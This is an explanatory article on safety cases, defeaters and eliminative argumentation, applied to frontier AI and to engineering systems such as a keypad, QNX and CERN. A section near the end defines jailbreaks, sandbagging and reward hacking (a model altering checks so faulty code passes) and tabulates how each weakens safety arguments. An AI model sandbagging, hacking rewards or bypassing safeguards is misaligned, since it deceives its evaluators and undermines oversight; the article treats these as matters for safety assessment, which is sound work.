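# Treating known attacks as defeaters in safety arguments for AI systems

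## What are a safety case and a defeater?

A safety case is an argument, laid out in explicit steps and backed by evidence, that people can safely use a particular system for a stated purpose and in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for decades for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and other systems whose failure can kill people. Since 2024, researchers and some developers have been adapting the method to advanced general-purpose AI systems. An assurance case is the same kind of argument about any property, such as security. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning in such an argument. Many defeaters come from known attacks on AI systems and from known ways that tests of these systems go wrong.

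*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that states the conditions under which all of this holds. In the paper's sketch for an AI system, the objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million per year. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The developer must therefore explain why a system that passes its tests is safe enough, not just list the completed tests. A reviewer checks that explanation before it reaches whoever decides on release, such as a board of directors or a regulator.

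Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics in energy, petrochemicals and transport complained that fixed design rules did not push developers to assess safety comprehensively, and safety cases spread as the alternative. AI researchers took the idea from these industries, chiefly through the paper by Buhl and colleagues and the earlier *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence that they do, and critics have long complained that they create a false sense of assurance.

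### A small example

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out what a safety case could look like for one risk, that an AI system helps people carry out cyberattacks. Cut down to its top layers, the argument looks like this:

- Top-level claim: deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Subclaim on conventional attacks: the system would not make attackers who use known methods more capable, even with every safeguard removed.
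    - Evidence: the system scored below a set threshold on tests of security skill.
  - Subclaim on novel attacks: the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.
    - Evidence: the developer monitors for such attacks, has a plan for revising the safety case, and has a procedure for taking the system offline.

The step from the two subclaims to the top-level claim is a decomposition. It works only if conventional and novel attacks together cover every possible attack, which they do by definition, since "novel" means "not conventional". Other decompositions, such as a list of risk scenarios, may turn out to have gaps.

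Getting from the test scores to the subclaim on conventional attacks requires a longer argument. The developer first picks a concrete scenario, in which someone with technical skills but no security training looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and asks whether the system would raise that person to the level of an apprentice in the field. Nobody can test this directly on real infrastructure, so the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are contained exercises that call on similar skills and are easy to score. If the system stays below the score that marks apprentice-level help, the developer replaces the claim about the real world with a claim about the exercises. Goemans and colleagues call this step substitution. It assumes that the exercises resemble the real work, that the threshold is in the right place, and that the testers drew out everything the system can do. Their template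 lists these assumptions as side-claims, each of which needs its own support.

Novel attacks don't allow this approach, because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. The second branch therefore rests on noticing trouble and reacting in time. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, fill in this branch with invented figures. One of their claims is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support it, about monitoring, about revising the safety case and about the emergency procedure. Call them A, B and C, and call the seven-day claim D. Even if all three are true, D does not yet follow, since a delay between one activity and the next could use up the week. So Barrett and colleagues add a side-claim that the activities follow one another without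 delay, which supplies the missing conditional:

A and B and C; if (A and B and C) then D; therefore D.

The logic is now simple, and all the doubt is about the premises. A reviewer who suspects that a decision to shut down a profitable product would be delayed by a few days knows which premise to challenge.

Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams. A diagram in Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), the notation both papers use, is a tree in which arguments connect claims to more specific claims and finally to evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is similar and has six elements: goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications.

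### Conclusions that new information can overturn

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows no matter what else one learns. For example, if Edith is going to Vienna or Rome, and she is not going to Rome, then she is going to Vienna. Most reasoning outside mathematics lacks this guarantee. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will reasonably conclude that Tweety can fly, and will reasonably drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, meaning that new information can take away the justification for a conclusion that was justified when the person drew it.

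The word comes from law. *Argumentation and Artificial Intelligence* (van Eemeren et al., 2014) traces it to a 1948 paper by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart observed that a defendant can answer a claim either by denying the facts or by granting them all and pleading a further circumstance that makes the case an exception.

The American philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting defeaters, and most later work relies on this distinction. Suppose P is a defeasible reason for believing Q. *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) defines a rebutting defeater as a reason for denying Q, and an undercutting defeater as a reason for doubting that P would be true only if Q were. Pollock's shorthand for what an undercutting defeater establishes is "P does not guarantee Q".

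Pollock's example is an object that looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red. The observer then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. Red light can make objects of other colours look red, so the object's look is no longer a reason to believe that it is red. But the lamp is no reason to think that the object has some other colour, because red things also look red under a red lamp. If a reliable witness had seen the object in daylight and reported that it was white, that report would have been a rebutting defeater.

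A more specific statistic can also undercut an inference. Van Eemeren and colleagues recount another of Pollock's examples, in which Jones is driving home. If 99 percent of drivers get home, that is a reason to expect that Jones will. But if Jones is too drunk to stand, and only half of such drivers get home, the 99 percent figure no longer supports any conclusion about Jones, though it is still true of drivers in general. Safety evidence can often be undercut in the same way. For example, a model's refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests is a poor guide to how it handles requests designed to get past its refusals.

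Pollock held that rebutting and undercutting defeaters were the only kinds. Prakken (2009), in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, added a third kind, undermining, which attacks a premise. Most earlier formal theories allowed either uncertain premises or uncertain inferences, but not both. Prakken's framework allows both, so an opponent can attack a premise, an inference or a conclusion. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University applied the same three kinds to assurance cases, and *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) states that there are no others.

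Whether there are two or three kinds of defeater probably matters less than it seems, because a premise usually rests on an earlier argument, and an attack on the premise rebuts or undercuts that argument. Engineers still benefit from a separate name for attacks on premises, because a safety case has a distinct layer of evidence, and checking whether a test report is accurate is a different job from checking what an accurate report proves. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses only Pollock's two kinds, and notes that engineers often deal with defeaters only implicitly, by worrying about whether their arguments hold up without writing the worries down.

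Goodenough and colleagues illustrate all three kinds with the argument that Tweety is a bird, birds can fly, and therefore Tweety can fly. If Tweety is a penguin, the conclusion is false, and the defeater is rebutting. If Tweety is a bat, the premise that Tweety is a bird is false, and the defeater is undermining. If Tweety is a juvenile of a species that flies, the premise is true but the conclusion is uncertain, so the defeater is undercutting. Only the penguin case gives a reason to believe that Tweety can't fly. In the bat case, the argument fails but its conclusion is still true, because bats can fly.

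All three kinds of defeater could also apply to the cyber example's subclaim that the system would not make conventional attackers more capable. A rebutting defeater would be a trial in which untrained people, working with the system, performed like apprentices on realistic work. An undermining defeater would be the discovery that the testers had run an older version of the model, or that the scoring program had marked correct answers as wrong. An undercutting defeater would be the discovery that the exercises had little to do with real attacks. Goemans and colleagues point out that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks on which the system does badly. The low score would then be accurate but would not support the subclaim.

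These discoveries call for different responses. After the trial, the developer has to change the system or give up the claim. After either of the other two, the system may still be as safe as everyone thought, but the developer lacks a reason to think so. A badly chosen test doesn't show that the system is dangerous, but it would be a mistake to keep citing it as evidence of safety.

Whether a defeater is undercutting or rebutting depends partly on how the argument is written down. In the fragment by Barrett and colleagues, a successful test of the emergency procedure supports the claim that the developer can take the system offline quickly. A side-claim adds that the test resembled real conditions. Their defeater is evidence that people would not follow the procedure under pressure. It undercuts the step from test to claim, but it also rebuts the side-claim, and Barrett and colleagues describe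 it as a rebutting defeater. Writing out a hidden assumption therefore lets the same evidence rebut a specific sentence instead of undercutting a larger step, so a reviewer can see which sentence is in doubt. The defeater can itself be challenged, for instance by a drill that puts staff under realistic pressure and finds that they do follow the procedure.

### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

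How much a finding weakens a safety argument depends on the kind of argument. In 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted AI safety arguments into categories, which later work has mostly kept.

An inability argument is that the system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in any realistic setting. The cyber example is an argument of this kind. In Clymer and colleagues' standard form, a red team (testers who play the attacker) works out how someone could cause the harm with an unrestricted system. The team then designs proxy tasks that the system would have to complete along the way, and shows that the system fails them even after further training on those tasks. The argument also has to cover the period after release, when users may find better ways of working with the system than the red team did. Because the claim is about an unrestricted system, it does not depend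 on filters or refusals.

Once a system can give real help with the harm, that argument no longer works. The developer can instead make a safeguards argument, which is that filters, refusals and account bans keep misuse rare even though the system is capable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out a full argument of this kind for an imaginary developer. The developer trains the assistant to refuse and runs separate classifiers over requests and answers. It also checks customers' identities, bans repeat offenders, pays for reports of weaknesses and patches those weaknesses daily. The top-level claim is that these safeguards keep the expected large-scale harm below a threshold. To support it, the developer measures how long a red team needs to get past the safeguards and estimates how many would-be attackers would give up if it took them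 that long. In the 2024 scheme this is a control argument, one that relies on measures around the system, applied here to misuse by people.

A trustworthiness argument makes the boldest claim, that the system could cause great harm and will not, because it reliably behaves as its designers intend. Its evidence is good behaviour across a wide range of tests, together with reasons to expect the same behaviour after release. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues see two obstacles to the second part. Users may collectively put far more effort into breaking a system than its evaluators did, and some inputs that cause terrible behaviour may be too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to turn up among millions of users. (The scheme also has a fourth family, deference to AI advisers that humans have good reason to trust, meant for systems more powerful still.)

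The authors expected developers to move along this sequence as systems grew more capable, and developers soon began to move away from inability arguments. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on these arguments. The 2025 paper on safeguards cites an OpenAI statement that its models were close to the company's high-risk threshold, and notes that Anthropic had switched on a stricter tier of safeguards for its latest release.

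### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In older industries, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired, whereas the AI versions concentrate on release. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the argument. On this view, an AI developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing alarming has supplied one part of a safety case.

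They also want the work around the argument to include systematic identification of hazards, even those well short of catastrophe, and a named owner for each remaining risk, who decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. They also object to details. The template by Goemans and colleagues attaches evidence directly to the subclaim on novel attacks without arguing why the evidence is enough. This criticism is fair, and the version by Barrett and colleagues partly fixes the problem. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues recommend that regulators read a "risk case" next to each safety case, apparently without noticing that British defence authorities had considered and rejected risk cases.

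AI researchers recommend safety cases because they have served other industries. This reason seems to hold only if AI developers also adopt the practices that served those industries, and it is unclear how many they can adopt. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that AI cases rely so heavily on testing because the models are opaque. Developers have to observe what a model does, while other engineers could derive a system's behavior from its design. Feakins and colleagues themselves doubt that formal verification will work for large neural networks. They also want developers to document their choices about training data and training methods, which is feasible. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins, Paterson and four co-authors, 2025) proposes a whole-system format along these lines.

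A company that builds a frontier model into its own product needs the developer's safety case to write one for the product. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers do not currently make these cases available.

Safety arguments for AI systems rely heavily on tests of finished models, which makes the arguments especially vulnerable to defeaters. If the main reason to believe a system is safe is that testers looked for problems and found none, then anything that casts doubt on the tests removes most of the support for that belief. An aircraft maker who loses confidence in one series of test flights, by contrast, still has the design calculations as evidence of safety.

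### Three findings and what they hit

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many requests. Clymer and colleagues (2025) use a strict definition, in which a universal jailbreak is a method that turns any question into an input that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give.

A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities. Goemans and colleagues distinguish this from the more ordinary problem of testers not trying hard enough to bring those abilities out.

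Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. A coding model does this when it makes a faulty program pass its checks by altering the checks instead of fixing the fault.

Sandbagging and reward hacking both make test scores misleading, but sandbagging undermines the inference drawn from the results, while reward hacking undermines the results themselves. If a model sandbags, the record that it failed the tasks is true, but the failure doesn't show that it is unable to do them. Reward hacking makes the record that the model completed the tasks false. The table lists the likely cases, since much depends on how a given safety case words its claims.

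| Finding | Kind of argument | Likely kind of defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Inability | Usually none, because the claim already assumes that safeguards are absent |
| Jailbreak | Safeguards | Rebutting, against the subclaim that getting past the safeguards takes great effort; the top-level claim about expected harm may survive |
| Sandbagging | Inability | Undercutting: a low score no longer indicates low ability |
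| Sandbagging | Trustworthiness | Rebutting: the model has deceived its testers |
| Reward hacking | Trustworthiness | Undermining, against the record of tasks completed; also rebutting, if the claim is that the model does what its designers intend |

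## How does eliminative argumentation turn removed doubts into confidence?

Eliminative argumentation supports a claim by listing the reasons to doubt it and removing as many as possible by showing them to be false. Confidence grows as fewer doubts remain. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt". Most safety cases instead start with a positive argument that critics then attack. Assurance 2.0 does too, and Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, treat eliminative argumentation as a contrary approach.

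### From Bacon to the Software Engineering Institute

In 1620 Francis Bacon complained about scientists who supported a theory by listing cases that fit it. He wanted someone studying heat to draw up separate tables of hot things, similar things that are not hot, and things that are hot to different degrees. An explanation of heat had to fit all three tables, and a single counterexample refuted it. Support for a theory grew with the variety of circumstances in which it held. The NASA memorandum *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) traces this history and notes that Bacon planned to define this kind of induction more precisely in a later volume but never did.

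The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen filled the gap in the 1970s. His favourite example was Karl von Frisch's work on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put sugar on blue cardboard and the bees came back to it, but they might have been following a smell or a shape, so he varied those too.

In Cohen's scheme, each field of science has a list of variables that have upset its generalisations before, with the most troublesome first. The first test varies the first variable, the second test varies the first two together, and so on. A hypothesis that survives up to test *i* out of *n* has the grade *i*|*n*. Suppose the list for bees is smell, shape and position, in that order. A hypothesis that survives changes of smell and shape, but fails when position changes as well, has the grade 2|3. Repeating the smell test a hundred times can't raise that grade, though it could lower it by exposing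 a mistake.

David Schum extended the idea to chains of reasoning, such as testimony in court. When a witness reports an event, the court infers that the witness believes the report, then that the witness's senses registered the event, and finally that the event happened. These steps raise questions about honesty, objectivity and eyesight, and unanswered questions accumulate along the chain. If two questions about honesty, one about objectivity and three about eyesight remain unanswered, the court is assuming that all six would have had favourable answers.

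*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) applied these ideas to assurance cases, replacing Cohen's variables with defeaters. If engineers have identified *n* defeaters and removed *i* of them, the claim has a "Baconian probability" of *i*|*n*. The notation is Cohen's, but his tests came in a fixed order and each included the tests before it. Defeaters have no fixed order and don't include one another, and Graydon's criticism starts from that difference.

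### What a passed test is worth

On this view, a passed test supports a claim only once someone has identified which doubt it removes. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate this with a small program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error so gross that running the block once would expose it. There are four rebutting defeaters, one for each block. A single successful test that runs through three of the blocks removes three defeaters, so the result is 3|4. A second test along the same path would remove none, so they call it irrelevant.

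Assuming a system is safe, rather than looking for reasons to doubt it, can be dangerous. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) recall the fatal crash of a Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Investigators found that everyone involved in the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for thirty years, so writing the safety case became a box-ticking exercise.

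Repetition can still help. Graydon reproduces an example from the Software Engineering Institute's 2015 report on the method, in which the claim is that a system fails in fewer than one use in a thousand, with 99 percent statistical confidence. Engineers can support this claim with 4,603 random test runs and no failures, because a system that failed once in a thousand uses would get through that many runs with a probability of 0.999^4603, or just under 1 percent. Every run adds support, and the method accommodates this by treating the whole series as the answer to one doubt, that a failure would show up somewhere in 4,603 runs.

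Cohen replied that a larger sample makes an estimate more reliable, but a higher grade requires evidence that the sample resembles the population the claim is about. If a developer sends a chatbot ten thousand harmful requests in English, the developer learns its English refusal rate very precisely, but this does not reduce the doubt about other languages.

### The keypad example

The fullest worked example in Goodenough and colleagues' 2013 paper is an argument that the key markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The paper presents the argument as a confidence map, a diagram that shows claims, evidence and defeaters, as well as the inference rules that other diagrams leave implicit.

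They begin with two rebutting defeaters. Experts who reviewed the keypad might find ambiguous markings, and users might have made errors because they misread the keys. Against the first, the developers offer a design review that found no ambiguities. Against the second, they offer logs that show no user errors. An ordinary safety case would probably stop there. The confidence map goes on to doubts about the evidence and about what follows from it:

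| Evidence | Doubt | Kind of defeater | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | The reviewed design is not the current one | Undermining | Removed |
| Design review | The review process was deficient | Undercutting | Removed |
| User logs | The logs are inaccurate | Undermining | Removed |
| User logs | There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Undercutting | Removed |
| User logs | The users were not typical | Undercutting | Open |
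| User logs | The conditions of use were not typical | Undercutting | Open |

Only six of the map's eight defeaters count, because more specific doubts have replaced the two original ones. For instance, if nothing is wrong with the review, the worry that a review would find ambiguities is gone. The developers have removed four of the six, so confidence in the claim is 4|6, read as "four out of six".

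A score of 4|6 means that the developers have removed four of the six doubts they identified. It can't be reduced like a fraction, because 2|3 would leave one open doubt instead of two. Nor is it a 67 percent probability that the markings are clear. A score of 0|6 would mean that nobody had removed any doubts yet, which could be true even of a perfectly good keypad, and 6|6 would mean only that the developers had dealt with every doubt they had thought of.

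Goodenough and colleagues are less interested in the total of six doubts than in the two still open, because these explain why confidence is incomplete and what would raise it. A manager who reads that the trial users may have been untypical can order a trial with nurses on a night shift, or decide that resolving the doubt isn't worth the expense. The score "four out of six" gives the manager too little information to make that choice.

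The example also shows how the score could mislead, since a perfect score can come from a short list of doubts as easily as from a good keypad. Both open doubts concern the logs, and the design review on its own would score 2|2. Developers who had never thought about user errors would therefore have reported total confidence, with less evidence than the developers who scored 4|6.

In principle, someone can always add another doubt. The developers removed the doubt about the review process by claiming that the reviewers followed accepted practice, but someone could still ask how the developers know that. Goodenough and colleagues stop when a claim or defeater seems so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible, and they mark that point on the map with a shaded circle. They admit that most people find the endless doubts disturbing at first. They answer that engineers always stop somewhere,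 and that a reviewer can see on the map where they stopped and object.

### Why the counts do not add up

Graydon objects to the number used to express confidence, but not to listing doubts and removing them. Cohen's grades are ordinal, like finishing positions in a race, which show the order of the runners but not the distances between them. The step from 1|*n* to 2|*n* may be much larger than the step from 3|*n* to 4|*n*, so adding or averaging the grades makes no sense. Cohen considered counting the tests that a hypothesis had passed, but rejected the idea partly because one variable can matter more than several others together.

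Defeaters also differ in importance. Graydon imagines a claim about software that rests on a test report. The testers may have run the wrong version of the software, or random memory errors may have corrupted the report while someone was typing it. Counting defeaters gives these two doubts equal weight.

Suppose a developer argues from low test scores that an AI model can't help with cyberattacks, and lists ten doubts. Nine are minor, such as memory errors, mislabelled columns and rounding, and the developer checks and removes them all. The tenth is that the testers ran the wrong version of the model, and nobody has looked into it. The score is 9|10. A second developer lists only two doubts, confirms that the testers ran the right version, and leaves the memory errors unexamined, for a score of 1|2. The second developer has the better argument, but the scores don't reflect that. Counting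 only the open doubts doesn't help either, since each developer has one.

Cohen's ordering would have prevented this. If every such argument were checked against the same ordered list of doubts, starting with the doubt about the wrong version, the first developer would fail at the first item and get a grade of zero, no matter how many later items were in order. Graydon adds that engineers wouldn't have to investigate the doubts in that order, but the ranks are meaningless without it. It isn't clear that safety engineers always have an empirical basis for such an order.

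The Software Engineering Institute's researchers knew that defeaters vary in importance. They replied that developers would not list trivial doubts just to score points for removing them, any more than they would pad a safety case with negligible hazards. This seems too trusting when a developer wants to release a product, but Graydon's answer doesn't depend on bad faith, because two honest analysts can divide the same uncertainty differently. In an example from the 2012 report itself, incomplete test coverage scores 1|2 or 3|4, depending on whether the analyst counts program paths or blocks of code. The report concludes that such numbers can't be compared directly, and that one doubt remains either way.

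The example with 4,603 test runs has the same problem. The confidence map splits the runs into a first batch of 4,100 and a second of 503, with a defeater for each. By the arithmetic above, the first batch alone gives about 98.3 percent confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand uses, and the second raises this to 99 percent. Yet counting removed doubts gives the two batches equal weight, because each removes one.

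Comparing different kinds of claim is harder still. Cohen thought that only the lowest and highest grades mean the same thing in every field, and Schum repeatedly warned against combining grades algebraically, though he added up the open questions about a witness. Graydon reconciles the two by keeping a separate rank for each step of the argument. Suppose one witness reaches the fourth question on honesty, the second on objectivity and the third on eyesight, and another reaches the third, second and first. The first witness can be ranked higher because they are at least as well supported at every step. If the second witness had done better on objectivity, neither could be ranked above the other. This method still doesn't allow comparisons between different kinds of claim, such as one about a witness and one about a keypad.

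A universal count might still be useful in practice if most defeaters were about equally important. Graydon knew of no evidence that they are, and recommended that researchers rename the measure and tell readers that nobody has validated it. By then, other researchers had already begun using the counts in probability distributions, which requires the counts to be real quantities.

The list of doubts, with the reason for removing or tolerating each one, is still useful without a confidence score. A 2011 method by Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon records this list and calculates nothing, and Graydon finds it faithful to Bacon and Cohen. That verdict comes from one of the method's authors, but the reasoning holds up. A reader can see from the list that the wrong-version doubt is open, and can tell without a score that this is serious. *Defeater Cards* (2026) also recommends recording how severe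 each doubt is and the reason for dismissing it. It warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and of confidence figures that people can manipulate to look rigorous.

### What engineers found when they used it

BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system certified under several safety standards, including the main one for road vehicles. Between 2010 and 2016, the company wrote six assurance cases for it. Each had a version in Goal Structuring Notation for the auditors and a numerical version, a Bayesian network, to convince the company's own safety engineers. All six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certificate, the engineers instead added defeaters to the diagrams. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that they found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. They fixed the trivial ones immediately. For those that would take longer to fix,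 they sent the certification body thirteen formal requests, each admitting a failure to follow the standard and setting out a plan to correct it.

Hobbs credits a change in the question the engineers asked. QNX requires programmers to publish the results of an automated code check whenever they submit a change for review. In earlier years, the engineers had asked whether programmers followed this rule. The programmers said yes, and an audit of random submissions supported their answer. In 2018, the engineers asked whether anyone could think of a time when the rule had not been followed. Some programmers then said that when a reviewer sent a change back for correction, the resubmitted version didn't always come with new results. This had bothered them for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

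Another doubt was that safety notices about bugs reached customers late. The engineers could not at first rule this out, and found that the notices had sometimes fallen behind their regular schedule. They also could not rule out that the faults they injected into the system during testing differed from random errors in the field, so they began making the tests more realistic.

This is one company's account of its own work, and any new method might have led people to re-examine old habits. Hobbs concedes that ordinary audits could have found all the problems described. But the problems had gone unnoticed in six professionally prepared cases, and it is believable that this happened because people had worries but no occasion to voice them. The benefit didn't depend on a score, since the new approach was not quantitative. It made the numerical version of the case unnecessary, though QNX was still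 exploring ways to add numbers.

A 2020 practitioner report by Diemert and Joyce covered seven industrial systems (four automotive, two rail and one industrial controller). The arguments ranged from 14 to 513 nodes (the boxes in the diagram). Diemert and Joyce reported that eliminative argumentation increased confidence in assurance cases and helped independent assessors. However, Viger, Joyce and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* that the lessons are informal and outsiders cannot see the full arguments.

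In a public case by Viger and colleagues, four engineers, three of them from the Canadian consultancy Critical Systems Labs, wrote an argument about the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage by its own particle beams. They worked from public documents and spent about 92 working days on it. The argument had 506 nodes, 105 of them defeaters. CERN's experts confirmed that ten of these defeaters were relevant and not spelled out in the public documents.

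The study doesn't establish that CERN had overlooked any of the ten. It also doesn't compare the method with another, and its co-authors include engineers from CERN and from the consultancy, which makes the software they used. A smaller finding, about dependencies between parts of the argument, may be more informative. The team divided the system into four parts and wrote a branch of the argument for each. They later found six places where one branch depended on another, and all six were beneath a defeater. For example, one part of the system absorbs stray beams safely only if the beam has its normal density, which a different part monitors. The engineers discovered this dependence by asking what could make the claim about absorption false.

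The same team found a use for counting doubts that doesn't require the doubts to be equally important. In *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, Millet, Diemert and colleagues report that the rate at which new defeaters appeared helped the engineers judge when they understood the collider well enough to ask CERN probing questions.

### Levels instead of counts

The 2023 paper by Diemert and colleagues, including Goodenough and Weinstock, replaces the counts with a pattern for "incremental assurance", in which engineers rate their confidence that a doubt is resolved as unknown, low, moderate or high. For each doubt, they write and justify a rule that assigns a level to each combination of evidence. For example, if the doubt is that a sorting routine contains a defect, code inspection and tests together give a moderate rating, and a later formal proof raises it to high. Reports of misbehaviour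 in the field can lower a rating.

Their main example is an air traffic control system that Raytheon Canada developed for Nav Canada, the country's air navigation service. The software identifies each aircraft by a code. If two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, a controller might see one's altitude displayed as the other's. The claim is that codes stay unique, apart from intervals too short to matter. One doubt is that an aircraft may arrive from elsewhere with a code already in use. The answer is that the system will detect the duplicate and that controllers and pilots will resolve it in time.

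Evidence for detection comes from software tests, simulations and past field data. But the simulations may have covered too few operating conditions. Their scripts come from real operations, which gives only low confidence that they covered enough. An analysis showing that the scripts cover the known hazardous scenarios would raise that confidence to high, but in the example it does not exist yet. The rules pass the low rating up the argument, so Diemert and colleagues conclude that they can't resolve the doubt about arriving aircraft with high confidence. An engineer who wants a better rating can trace the low one back to the missing analysis.

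These levels avoid Graydon's complaint about arithmetic because nobody adds them. They probably don't solve the problem of comparing claims, because "moderate" for a sorting routine and "moderate" for a simulation come from separate judgements about different evidence. The rules also have to set how much open doubt is tolerable at each step. Diemert and colleagues say that allowing none would be impractical because real systems almost always have some. They leave the formal treatment of combined ratings to further research.

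It is unclear how many engineers assess confidence in any such way. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed practitioners because little was known about which methods they use. Open doubts have reportedly affected at least one decision. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) describes a high-risk piece of infrastructure whose deployment was delayed because of the nature of the doubts that came up while engineers were preparing its assurance case.

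## What happens to a safety case while a defeater is open, sustained or refuted?

One open defeater can leave the top-level claim of a safety case unsupported in Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed as a stricter way of writing assurance cases. Eliminative argumentation gives partial credit, so the keypad argument with four of its six doubts removed scored 4|6. Under Assurance 2.0, the same argument would be unfinished until the developers had settled the other two doubts or accepted them on the record.

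### Indefeasible confidence

The strictness comes from a standard called indefeasibility. Confidence in a claim is indefeasible when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Engineers must know about the doubts that remain, examine them and make a conscious decision about each one. They don't have to remove every doubt, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider impossible. A case falls short if there may be doubts that nobody knows about, or if someone has noticed a doubt that nobody has dealt with.

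Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, took the standard from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, and an example from Bertrand Russell shows a problem with that definition. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes it. It is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, yet she doesn't seem to know the time. A safety engineer would object that she never considered whether the clock was working.

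A defeater can also have a defeater of its own. In another standard example, someone sees a man who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a library book, and concludes that Tom stole it. Tom's mother says that Tom is away and that his identical twin was in the library. Her report would defeat the conclusion, but she has dementia and there is no twin, so the report is itself defeated. Philosophers therefore amended the standard to require that a belief have no *undefeated* defeaters, which seems to allow an endless regress.

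Rushby argues that engineers have to settle for well-justified beliefs, because only an omniscient being could check that a belief is true. They can stop investigating when they can't imagine any new information that would change their verdict. The value of this standard depends on how hard they have tried to imagine such information, and Rushby thinks the standard works best where engineers can list the possibilities in advance, as they can for a conventional aircraft. Listing them is harder for software produced by machine learning, because its internal structure is opaque.

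### How doubt moves up the argument

Bloomfield and colleagues give each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. "Unsupported" covers claims that nobody has backed up yet as well as claims in dispute. The main rules are:

- An assumption counts as true if someone has explicitly labelled and justified it. Any other claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported.
- A claim about what a test measured is true if the evidence is there. A claim about what the measurement means is true if the evidence strongly favours it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, and otherwise unsupported.
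- A claim that rests on other claims is true if all of them are true, including any side-claims. Otherwise it is unsupported.
- If a defeater is false, it has no effect. If it is true or unsupported, the claim it targets becomes unsupported, no matter how much other evidence there is for that claim.

Under the third rule, doubt about one claim spreads to the claims that rest on it. In the earlier cyber example, a reviewer might doubt that the exercises resemble real attacks. That side-claim becomes unsupported, then the subclaim about conventional attacks, and finally the top-level claim. The reviewer can raise the doubt without proof, even in a note as vague as "I think there's something missing here", because the method treats a doubt as a defeater that nobody has investigated yet.

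False values spread differently. When a supporting claim is false, the rules make the higher claim unsupported instead of false. Suppose a developer argues that if the filter works and nobody can steal the model, then the system is safe. If the filter turns out not to work, the system could still be safe, since the model might contain no dangerous knowledge. Concluding that the system is unsafe would be denying the antecedent, a logical mistake that the rules avoid.

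An open defeater affects the claims above it in the same way as a sustained one, but someone still has to finish investigating it. If a defeater is sustained, the developer has to revise the argument, and possibly the system, or explicitly accept the flaw as a residual doubt. After a revision, the developer can mark the defeater as "addressed", and it stays in the file as a comment.

A refuted defeater leaves the main argument unchanged, but it too stays as a comment, so that later reviewers with the same worry can find the answer. *Defeater Cards* recommends also recording the assumptions behind the answer, so that someone rechecks it if circumstances change.

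Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with an electrician who has installed a light. The claim that the light is OK rests on three subclaims, about the bulb, the switch and the wiring, and on a side-claim that nothing else needs checking. Someone objects that all three parts might work now but fail soon. The electrician answers part of the objection by showing that the bulb is a long-life LED. Nobody has looked into how long the switch and the wiring will last, so the defeater stays open and the top-level claim is unsupported. The remedy is to rewrite the claim to cover the future as well as the present. Bloomfield and colleagues add that in normal practice an engineer would concede the point immediately and revise the case, without first investigating the bulb.

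### Exploratory and exact defeaters

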